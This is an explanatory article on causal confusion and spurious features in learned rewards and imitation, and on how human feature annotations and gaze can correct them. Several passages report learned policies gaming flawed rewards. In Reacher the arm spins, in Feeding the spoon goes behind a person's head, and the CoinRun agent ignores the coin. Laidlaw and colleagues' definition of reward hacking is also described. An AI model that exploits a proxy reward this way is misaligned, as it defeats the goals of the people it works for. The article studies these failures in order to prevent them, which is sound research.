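# Correcting causal confusion and spurious features in learned rewards with human feature annotations

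## What is causal confusion in a learned reward, and what can a feature annotation add?

Causal confusion happens when a machine learning system relies on something that accompanies good behaviour instead of what makes the behaviour good. Any system that learns from people is at risk, because a record of what people did or chose usually leaves out why. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program that learns to drive from images of such trips can learn to brake in response to the light instead of the pedestrian. Systems that learn to score behaviour from human judgements can fail in the same way. One remedy is to ask people for a little more information with each demonstration or choice, such as which feature of the situation mattered, which did not, or what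 the reason was. A statement of this kind is a feature annotation.

### Policies, rewards and preferences

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the positions of a robot arm and the objects on a table, and takes an action. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy. The reward function gives each step a number, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers.

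For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that captures what a person wants. The true reward scores behaviour as the person values it, and the learner has no direct access to it. In simulated experiments, researchers define a true reward and use it to generate a simulated person's answers.

Imitation does not use a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner fits a function that predicts an expert's action from the observed state. This needs an expert who can demonstrate the task, which is not always possible. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, point out that people struggle to steer every joint of a robot arm through a motion, and that people who say they want a self-driving car to drive as they do turn out to prefer a more defensive one.

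Comparisons require less effort from people. A person picks the better of two trajectories, and an algorithm fits a reward to many such choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy that scores highly under the learned reward, so any mistake in that reward passes into the policy.

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

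P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

The probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. If the rewards are equal, each option has a probability of 0.50. A difference of 2 gives the better option a probability of 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives it 0.98. The model therefore allows for people sometimes picking the worse option, and doing so less often when the gap is wide. Fitting the reward means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the parameters are the weights.

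### Causes and distractors

A causal feature is a property of a situation or behaviour that affects the true reward or, in imitation, the expert's action. A distractor feature is visible to the learner but affects neither. Distractors can mislead the learner when they correlate with causal features, as they often do. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*: a distractor and a causal feature can share a common cause, or data collection can link them. The result is a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the training data but not in general.

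Causal and spurious features differ in what happens when someone deliberately changes them. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between observing and intervening with a farmer's sprinkler. Days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes fall mostly in certain seasons, so records of those days mix the effect of the sprinkler with the effect of the season. A farmer who sets the sprinkler to ten minutes by hand breaks the link between season and running time. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to preferences and call a feature spurious if changing it, with the causal features held fixed, leaves the preference unchanged. They also count length as spurious when annotators may prefer the longer of two equally good answers but the designers do not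 want length to govern what the system does. Classifying a feature as spurious is therefore partly a decision about which human preferences the system should follow.

Relying on a distractor may cause a learner no visible problems until there is a distribution shift, meaning that the situations it encounters differ from those in its training data. The shift can come from a change in the environment, such as moving a robot to another kitchen, or from optimisation itself, because a policy optimised for high scores can reach states that no training trajectory contained.

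### Two boxes and three explanations

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison, the annotator prefers a large red box to a small blue one because it is larger, so size is the causal feature and colour is a distractor.

Let size be 1 for large and 0 for small, and colour 1 for red and 0 for blue. The difference between the large red box and the small blue one is then (1, 1). Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of size and colour, and a slightly careless annotator picks the large red box in 88% of the comparisons. Three different sets of weights fit these choices equally well, but they predict different choices when the colours are swapped, so that the large box is blue, the small one is red and the difference is (1,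 −1).

| Weights (size, colour) | Large red box chosen over small blue box | Large blue box chosen over small red box |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): only size counts | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2): only colour counts | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1): both count equally | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Any two weights that add up to 2 would fit equally well. A thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because each multiplies the likelihood of all three weightings by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. An annotator who never made a mistake would not help either. The fit would then push the sum of the weights upwards without limit, but the data would still not determine how to divide it. The split has to depend on something else, such as the starting point of training or a built-in penalty on large weights. The common penalty on the sum of squared weights favours (1, 1), for which the sum is 2,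 compared with 4 for either of the others. A learner with that penalty ends up choosing at random between the swapped boxes.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can remain compatible with human data no matter how much is collected. It also shows that this ambiguity is harmless as long as they all lead to the same result in the intended use. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. The ambiguity between the three weightings of the boxes does matter, because they lead to different choices of box once the colours swap.

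Real data are seldom this lopsided, but a partial correlation can mislead too. Moya and colleagues analysed Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, in a simplified case where it amounts to fitting weights on feature differences. They found that a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Preferred answers may have more of it on average (they may be longer, for example), or it may vary with a causal feature and pick up some of that feature's weight. Both depend on the make-up of the data, not its quantity, so adding more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove the reliance on the spurious feature.

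Their theorem holds "generically", which allows for exceptions. In their equations, the two contributions cancel if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, depend only on causal features, and include pairs in which the cause and the distractor don't vary together. More data then fixes the problem. Annotators who prefer long or flattering answers violate the second condition, and the box data violate the third.

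### Neither overfitting nor goal misgeneralisation

Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that does well on held-out preferences but yields poor true reward when a policy is optimised against it. Causal confusion is one cause. Another is partly correct use of a causal feature, where the learner picks up a relation between the feature and the reward that holds only over the range of the training data. Causal confusion can stay harmless for a long time. For example, if every large box the robot encounters is red, a reward for redness still works.

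Causal confusion differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned accidental patterns in its training sample, so it does worse on new examples from the same source. In the box example, the new examples also show large red boxes beside small blue ones, so a reward for colour does as well on them as a reward for size. Tien and colleagues used this difference as a diagnostic. They first checked that accuracy on held-out preferences was high, which rules out too little data or too small a model. They then checked whether the learned reward scored the bad policy above a policy trained on the true reward. If it did, the problem was the reward rather than a failed search for a policy. A later section covers their findings.

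Goal misgeneralisation can look much like causal confusion in a learned reward, but the training reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a model acting as though it were pursuing an unintended goal, despite correct feedback throughout training, while keeping the skills the intended goal needs. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

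In CoinRun, the reward function was correct, and the spurious correlation entered through the policy. When a reward is learned from preferences, the flaw can enter earlier, in the reward itself, and a policy that optimises that reward perfectly still goes wrong. Both faults can also occur together. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) have since studied how agents' goals generalise on a much larger scale, with over 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments, and they single out salient features as a driver. The field uses its terms loosely. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post on the work of Moya and colleagues, treats goal misgeneralisation, shortcut learning and spurious correlation as names for the same kind of problem. The distinction between a faulty reward and a faulty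 policy matters here because most feature annotations act on the learned reward, so they cannot help when only the policy is at fault. Some annotations, however, act on a policy directly.

### What a statement about features adds

More varied data would solve the problem with the two boxes. Twenty comparisons with the colours exchanged would be enough to tell the weightings apart, since the large box would win about 18 of them if only size counts, 2 if only colour counts and 10 if both do. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues likewise found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. But somebody has to know to vary the colour or the coin's position. With dozens of features there are many correlations to break, and the data don't show which ones will matter.

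A person who says "because it is larger" supplies the missing information without any new boxes. How informative that answer is depends on how the learner interprets it. Basu and colleagues assume that people name a feature with a probability that rises with its weight and with how far the two options differ on it. Under their formula, with the noise setting at 1, a person shown the original red and blue boxes would answer "size" with probability 0.88 if only size counts, 0.12 if only colour counts and 0.50 if both count equally. These probabilities are the same as those for the swapped boxes in the table above, so one answer about the original pair is as informative as one choice between the swapped boxes. If the three weightings start out equally likely, one answer of "size" raises the probability that only size counts to 0.59, and five such answers raise it to 0.94.

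On a stronger reading, not mentioning colour is a sign that colour is irrelevant. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features were important for a choice and infer that the others were not. They then swap the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keep the preference label. In the box example, this swap augmentation adds a comparison in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one.

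Under the stronger reading, a learner gets more information from each answer but can also infer too much. If a person's true weights are 1.5 for size and 0.5 for colour, "because it is larger" is an honest account of their main reason, but a learner that concludes colour is irrelevant loses a real, if minor, preference. A question about the main reason elicits only that size mattered most, not that nothing else mattered.

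Another way to mark a feature as irrelevant is to add ties to the data. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds pairs that differ only in spurious features and lets either option win with equal probability. In the box example, such a pair would be a red box and a blue box of the same size. A reward based on colour alone would give the red box an 88% chance of winning, and the mixed reward would give it 73%, so only the reward based on size fits the even split. The method builds these pairs with a known transformation of the spurious feature, so here too someone must already have identified the feature.

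People can give information about features in several forms, and each form puts different data into the learning algorithm.

| Form of annotation | Question to the person | Data for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the responsible feature (a feature query) | Which feature did most to make you prefer this option? | One feature from a fixed list, as evidence about the weights |
| Comparing feature by feature | Whose size do you prefer? Whose colour? | A separate preference label for each feature, beside the label for the whole option |
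| Flagging irrelevance | Does this difference matter for the task? | New examples in which the feature changes and the label or the action stays the same |
| Giving a reason in words | Why is this one better? | A sentence, turned into a direction in the model's internal representation, on which the preference should rest |
| Marking relevant inputs | Which features matter, and where in the behaviour do they appear? | The stretches of a trajectory that belong to each feature |

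Basu and colleagues use feature queries, while Peng and colleagues use feature-by-feature comparisons and also infer irrelevance from what people leave out. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) uses an explicit irrelevance flag: after a robot fails, the user says whether a changed concept in the scene is irrelevant to the task. The answer is used to generate extra demonstrations for the policy, without learning a reward. Hwang and colleagues use reasons given in words. They also describe the last form in the table, in which Holk and colleagues (2024) combined a predefined set of features with human prompts to pick out the matching segments of a trajectory.

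Only some of these methods were designed to correct causal confusion. Basu and colleagues wanted to learn a reward from fewer questions, and Peng and colleagues also emphasise quick convergence with fewer comparisons. Learning the right reward sooner is useful, but it does not prove that the reward will still work when a correlation from training no longer holds. Hwang and colleagues tested this directly by training on boxes whose colour and size were correlated, then evaluating with the colours swapped.

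Every form of annotation also needs a link between the person's words and the learner's inputs. A fixed list of features provides that link if "size" is on the list and the system can measure it. A learner that receives only camera images has no entry for size, so Hwang and colleagues pass the stated reason through a language model and train the trajectory's representation to align with it.

A learner can also tell the person which features to focus on. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people who teach a robot attend to some features and neglect others, so a feature can matter to the person and still not show up reliably in the demonstrations. Their system sorts features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, using a language model to help identify the irrelevant ones. It then asks for comparisons that differ in the poorly taught features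 and tells the person to concentrate on those. A distractor should end up with a weight near zero, but a neglected causal feature needs a weight that the demonstrations could not supply. A learner that mistook the neglected feature for a distractor would discard something the person cares about.

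## How does an imitator pick up the wrong cue, and can questions to the expert correct it?

The term "causal confusion" comes from research on imitated policies, not learned rewards. De Haan and colleagues illustrate it with two hypothetical copies of the same driving network. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, and the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's braking well on recorded trips, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The network with the full view brakes when the dashboard's brake light is on, but that light comes on only when the network brakes. De Haan and colleagues treat worse driving with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

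### Where the false cue comes from

At each moment the expert observes a state, made up of features such as the road, the pedestrian and the dashboard light, and takes an action. Only some of these features influence the action, but all of them depend on the previous state and action. If a driver was braking a moment ago, the light is on now and the driver is probably still braking. The previous state and action are therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes the light and the braking occur together even though the light does not affect the driver.

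This link almost never fails in the demonstrations, but it does once the imitator takes over, because the imitator's own actions now produce the states it sees. A robust policy has to predict what the expert would do if someone set each feature by hand. Switching the light on and off while watching the driver would quickly show that the light doesn't affect what the driver does.

Recordings alone may not reveal which features cause the expert's actions. A standard statistical test checks whether a feature still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, after adding the previous action to the inputs as a distractor. On their own, the two causal features carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the distractor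 carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 respectively. The test would discard all three features, because in a deterministic simulator the previous state and action already determine the present state.

### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues compared two versions of five simulated tasks: MountainCar, a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version, the policy also received the previous action, either as an extra number among its inputs or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the original version, the screen had no symbol, and random noise replaced the extra number. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

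All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies trained on the original inputs earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained on the confounded inputs needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but still scored worse when it played. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations lacked the inconsistency of human behaviour.

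A symbol that displays the last action is an artificial distractor. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues used results from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. The policies learned from 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. Some also saw the car's recent positions, drawn into an overhead view of the scene. In the table below, perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the expert's held-out actions, so lower is better. Distance is how far the car drove, on average, between interventions by the game's AI, which took over when the car got stuck.

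| Overhead view | Recent positions shown | Perplexity | Distance | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Facing the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Facing north | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| Facing north | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

History improved the predictions in both views but cut the distance by 46% in one and 59% in the other. The distance fell even though Wang and colleagues had regularly disturbed the expert's steering during data collection to obtain examples of recovery from errors. They attributed the result to overfitting to the expert's data, but ordinary overfitting would have raised the perplexity on held-out data, and here it fell. The explanation of de Haan and colleagues fits better. Recent positions reveal recent actions, and a model that repeats the last action can predict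 a driver very well while driving badly. Nobody tested this explanation directly by intervening on the history, so the only evidence for it here is that the symptoms match.

### Asking the expert where the candidate policies disagree

The remedy treats each possible set of causes as a hypothesis and uses the expert's answers to choose among them. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that determines which features a policy may use. With n features, there are 2^n masks. The procedure has four steps.

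1. Train one network to act under every mask. For each training example, the algorithm draws a mask at random, sets the hidden features to zero and gives the network both the remaining features and the mask. Training a separate policy for each mask would be hopeless, since 30 features already allow more than a billion masks.
2. Run a mixture of these policies in the environment and record the states they reach. Each state receives a disagreement score, which is the average divergence between the action probabilities under a single mask and those of the whole mixture.
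3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
4. Fit a probability distribution over masks. The algorithm samples masks, measures how well each one predicts the expert's answers, and uses linear regression to estimate one weight per feature. Masks that predict the answers well become more probable, and the most probable mask gives the final policy.

Suppose there are only two masks, one that reveals the pedestrian and one that reveals the brake light. A pedestrian steps out while the light is off. The policy that sees the pedestrian brakes with probability 0.95 and the policy that sees the light brakes with probability 0.05, so the mixture brakes half the time and the disagreement score is 0.49. If the expert answers "brake", that answer is 19 times as probable under the pedestrian hypothesis as under the light hypothesis. If the light is already on, both policies brake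 with probability 0.95 and the score is zero, so asking the expert would not help distinguish the two hypotheses.

The expert in this method answers questions about actions, and the algorithm infers from the answers which features matter. With feature queries, which a later section covers, the expert answers questions about the features themselves. Questions about actions don't require the expert to know what the learner's inputs are or to be able to explain a decision, but the learner must first find a situation in which the hypotheses lead to different actions.

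### Fewer questions than DAgger, but not everywhere

The standard method for querying an expert during imitation is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to stop errors from compounding. A cloned policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make up to T²ε errors over T steps, because a single mistake can lead it into states the expert never visited. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that limit is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later states.

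DAgger repeatedly runs the current policy, collects the expert's action for each state it visits, adds these examples to the training data and retrains. Under certain conditions, the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows only in proportion to the task length T. This guarantee is most useful when the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes.

DAgger can also correct causal confusion. An imitator that brakes only when the brake light is on will roll towards a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert will label that state "brake". But DAgger also collects labels in many states where every hypothesis predicts the same action. On MountainCar and Hopper, the disagreement method of de Haan and colleagues identified the correct causes and earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar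 and tens of thousands on Hopper. The disagreement method still closed only part of the gap between the confounded and the original inputs.

The expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward, which is plausible in games where a few actions matter much more than the rest. A second version of their method, which plays whole episodes under different masks and favours the masks with higher total scores, did help in all three games. However, it requires a score from the environment, so it can't be used when people are supposed to teach the reward.

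Both versions also need inputs that separate the features. If one input mixes the pedestrian with the light, no mask can keep one and hide the other. To measure this effect, de Haan and colleagues rotated the three inputs of MountainCar so that each became a blend of all three. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −165 with the blended inputs and −140 with the separate ones (values nearer zero are better). Camera images have this problem without any rotation. For the Atari games, a second network compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, but each number may not correspond to one object or property.

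### Removing the cue without asking anyone

Later methods tried to work without querying the expert. An experimenter can usually choose how a demonstration begins, so in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) start each one from a randomly drawn state that doesn't depend on anything that came before. The algorithm then masks each observed feature unless it finds some part of the starting state that is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions. The same test could in principle run on later moments, but by then almost everything is related through a shared past.

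Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method never masks a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert responds only to information about the underlying state, and so isn't misled by distractors. They tested the method on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. In both, a coloured mark in the corner of the image revealed the previous action. The masked policies did much better than plain cloning. On the pole task they did almost as well as policies trained with the mark covered by hand, but on the arm task a gap remained, probably because the compressed image did not separate the features cleanly. An optimal controller supplied the demonstrations, so this study involved no human expert either.

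Another approach discourages the policy from depending on any single object, without identifying the causes. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) presents a version called OREO. A network first groups similar-looking parts of each image, such as the paddles, the background or the score in Pong. During training, the algorithm then hides each group with probability 0.5, so the policy has to act without seeing the score in about half of the examples, and without seeing the paddles in about half.

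On 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, OREO reached a mean of 105.6% of human performance, compared with 73.2% for cloning and 71.7% for the masked network of de Haan and colleagues without its query stage. The medians were much closer, at 51.2% for OREO and 44.1% for cloning, so a minority of games account for much of the difference in means. In the driving simulator CARLA, success on routes with one turn rose from 43% to 70%. Pfrommer and colleagues object that OREO only weakens the policy's reliance on a distractor. OREO treats the causes the same way, because it has no information about which objects matter.

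### Gaze as a sign of what matters

Human gaze could supply that information with little extra effort, because an eye tracker can record where people look while they demonstrate a task. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) turns the recorded gaze into a map that is bright where the person looked, including shortly before and after the current frame. Training penalizes the squared difference between this map and the pattern of activity in the policy's image network, so the policy needs no eye tracker once it is trained.

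The method assumes that gaze depends on the causes, not on distractors. A blinking light that attracts the eye would violate this assumption, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and discarded episodes in which the player was distracted or performed poorly. They then trained policies with and without the previous action drawn on the screen.

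Using gaze improved on cloning by an average of 13.0% on the normal games and 27.1% on the confounded ones, where the researchers had planted a false cue. The gain was larger on the confounded games, so gaze seems to help the imitator resist the false cue as well as improve its play in general. On the same confounded games, OREO improved on cloning by 11.3%, and the two methods together improved on it by 29.3%.

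Training on gaze reduced the damage from the planted cue but did not remove it. In the game Qbert, the cue cut the score of plain cloning by 58% and that of the gaze-trained policy by 37%. In DemonAttack, the losses were 64% and 61%. In CARLA, with 71 minutes of recorded driving, gaze improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for policies that copy the expert's past actions from a sequence of frames. The driving results with position history suggest that kind of confusion.

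More recent work applies gaze to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) had no eye tracker, so they used a separate model to predict where a person would look. They then trained the robot model with a penalty that shifted its attention towards those places. The success rate on LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must pick out objects by their position, rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

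Real gaze appears to work better than predicted gaze. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people operating a two-armed robot through its own cameras, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations. On six tasks, average success was 59.5% without gaze, 67.2% with predicted gaze and 73.5% with real gaze. Pulling the model's attention towards the centre of the image lowered success to 55.5%, so the benefit doesn't come merely from concentrating attention. Success also depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, falling to 58.0% at ten times the best setting and to 38.0% with a very strong penalty.

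The larger test covered 18 real-world tasks with 100 attempts each. Half of the attempts took place in scenes changed by moving objects, altering their appearance or adding unfamiliar distractors. Training with gaze raised success from 55.8% to 66.8% in the standard scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in the changed ones. Changing the scene therefore lowered success by 15.5 percentage points without gaze and 16.5 with it, although the gaze-trained policies kept a slightly larger share of their standard performance (75% compared with 72%). Gaze made these robots better at the tasks in general, with little sign of a specific gain in robustness to distribution shift.

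*Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses gaze to mark the model's input instead of adding a penalty during training. It draws a crosshair on the camera image where the operator looked and trains the robot model on the marked images. When the robot works alone, a small predictor places the crosshair. Across six two-armed tasks with 50 attempts each, mean success rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. A training penalty based on the same recordings reached 33.3% and lowered success on two tasks, including towel folding, which fell from 42% to 20%. Zhou and colleagues took the penalty's strength from the earlier work with predicted gaze, so poor tuning may partly explain its weak result.

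The benefit depended on where the crosshair was placed. When the robot had to catch a rolling ball, it succeeded 52% of the time with a crosshair at the predicted human gaze, 14% with no crosshair and 10% with a randomly placed one. The operators tended to look ahead to where they would intercept the ball, and a crosshair on its current position gave only 12%. In a bowl-stacking task, removing the crosshair from a trained policy reduced success from 72% to 58%, still well above the 38% of a policy trained without gaze. The experiments used one robot and one base model, and did not include a test in which a spurious correlation seen in training no longer held.

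Even a perfect eye tracker can't separate a cause from a distractor in the same place, because gaze marks only a location in the image. Someone who chooses a large red box over a small blue one looks at the boxes whether they are choosing by size or by colour. A learner can therefore use gaze to ignore a light in the corner of the dashboard, but not to work out which property of a box matters.

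## Why can an accurate reward model produce bad behaviour, and does deleting irrelevant features cure it?

Developers usually judge a learned reward by how well it predicts preferences outside its training data. A reward can do well on this test and still produce bad behaviour, just as the confused imitators behaved badly despite low prediction error. Tien and colleagues found this in several simulated robot tasks, then tried to fix it by deleting every input that has no effect on the true reward.

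### High accuracy, low success

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a particular spot on a person's arm. The true reward for each task was the reward function its developers had written. The experiment had three steps.

1. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while it took random actions 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. The recordings ranged from skilled to aimless behaviour.
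2. They compared every possible pair of trajectories, and the one with the higher true reward always won. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which make 52,326 pairs. A neural network then fitted a reward to these choices under the Bradley-Terry model.
3. They trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and a benchmark policy on the true reward for equally long.

The labels contained no errors and the reward model's inputs included every causal feature, which is better than you could expect in a real project. The table gives the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs.

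| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one (last two columns). This is reward misidentification, and more data did little to prevent it in two of the three tasks. Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised success from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching, but from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding. In Reacher, the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even as test accuracy rose.

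HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, was an exception. With the largest dataset, the learned reward scored the benchmark policy at 816 and the policy trained on that reward at 191, so the remaining poor performance came from the policy search. Tien and colleagues attribute the exception to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs.

All these preferences came from a formula, but the same gap appears with human judgements. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses a robot planner that starts from a cloned policy. At each step, the planner generates 256 variations on the policy's next moves, scores them with the learned reward and executes a weighted average of them. Harder search puts more of the weight on the top-scoring plans.

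In a simulated drawer task, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing their true scores. When the researcher could decide between two clips, the choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the resulting reward model reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs, but hard search on the learned reward opened it in none of 20, and average true return fell by 76%. Hard search on the true reward succeeded every time.

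The failures came from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept the true ranking but dropped those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer. When they dropped 55 random pairs instead, it again succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. A planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, so its choice depends on how close pairs are ordered. Nobody traced these failures to a distractor, so the experiment is evidence of misidentification but not specifically of causal confusion. The problem also did not appear in every task, since harder search improved the true return in a window-opening task.

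A reward model can also have high average accuracy but judge one kind of failure poorly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that compares camera images of a robot with a written instruction. When the instruction was to open the middle drawer, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. This fell to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the failure was opening the upper drawer instead. The average stayed high because these failures made up just 17% of the total and most of the others were easy to recognise.

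Training a policy on Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on a signal for actual completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. Someone who checked only Robometer's overall accuracy and the policy's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures. On a physical robot, these failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

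Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both successes and wrong-object failures with one rule. Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviour it can replace. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both outcomes scored far above the overall average, so both became more frequent and attempts that achieved little became rarer, even though wrong-object failures scored slightly lower than successes.

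### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward made the arm spin. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the size of the action, but the learned reward also put a slight positive weight on joint speed. That weight did little harm on the training data, but Tien and colleagues found that optimisation drove the arm to speeds absent from that data. Suppose that missing the target by half a metre lowers the reward by 0.5 and each unit of joint speed adds 0.01. At a speed of 5, the bonus is 0.05 and changes few rankings, but at a speed of 200 it is 2.0, which more than makes up for missing the target.

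In Feeding, the learned reward misused a causal feature, the offset between the spoon and the mouth. The true reward falls as the spoon moves away from the mouth in any direction, but the learned reward rose steadily as the spoon moved one way, even after it had passed the mouth. As a result, the robot pushed the spoon into, past and behind the person's head. The following numbers illustrate the difference along a single line.

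| Position of the spoon | Reward based on distance | Reward based on signed offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm beyond the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree on every comparison between positions in front of the mouth. If nearly all the training trajectories stay there, the held-out ones will too, and testing on them will not show how the rewards differ. The difference appears during optimisation, which searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that the reward model greatly overrates.

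Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy earns. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars behave much as human drivers do. When an algorithm optimises average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse.

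### Saliency, KL divergence and EPIC distance

Tien and colleagues used three tools to examine the failed rewards, including saliency maps, which show the gradient of the reward with respect to each input, or how much the reward would change if that input changed slightly. They plotted these gradients at each moment of a trajectory, alongside the range over which each feature varied. The range matters because a feature with a small gradient can still have a large effect on the reward if its values become very large, as joint speeds did in Reacher.

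Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied saliency maps to reward models trained directly on true reward values. In one test, an agent on a grid received a reward of 1 for stepping onto a goal block, which hid the block from view. The map suggested that the model used only the picture after the step, so they guessed that it had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal. They confirmed this by erasing the goal from a picture, which produced an output close to 1. In the Atari game Seaquest, another reward model relied on the score display.

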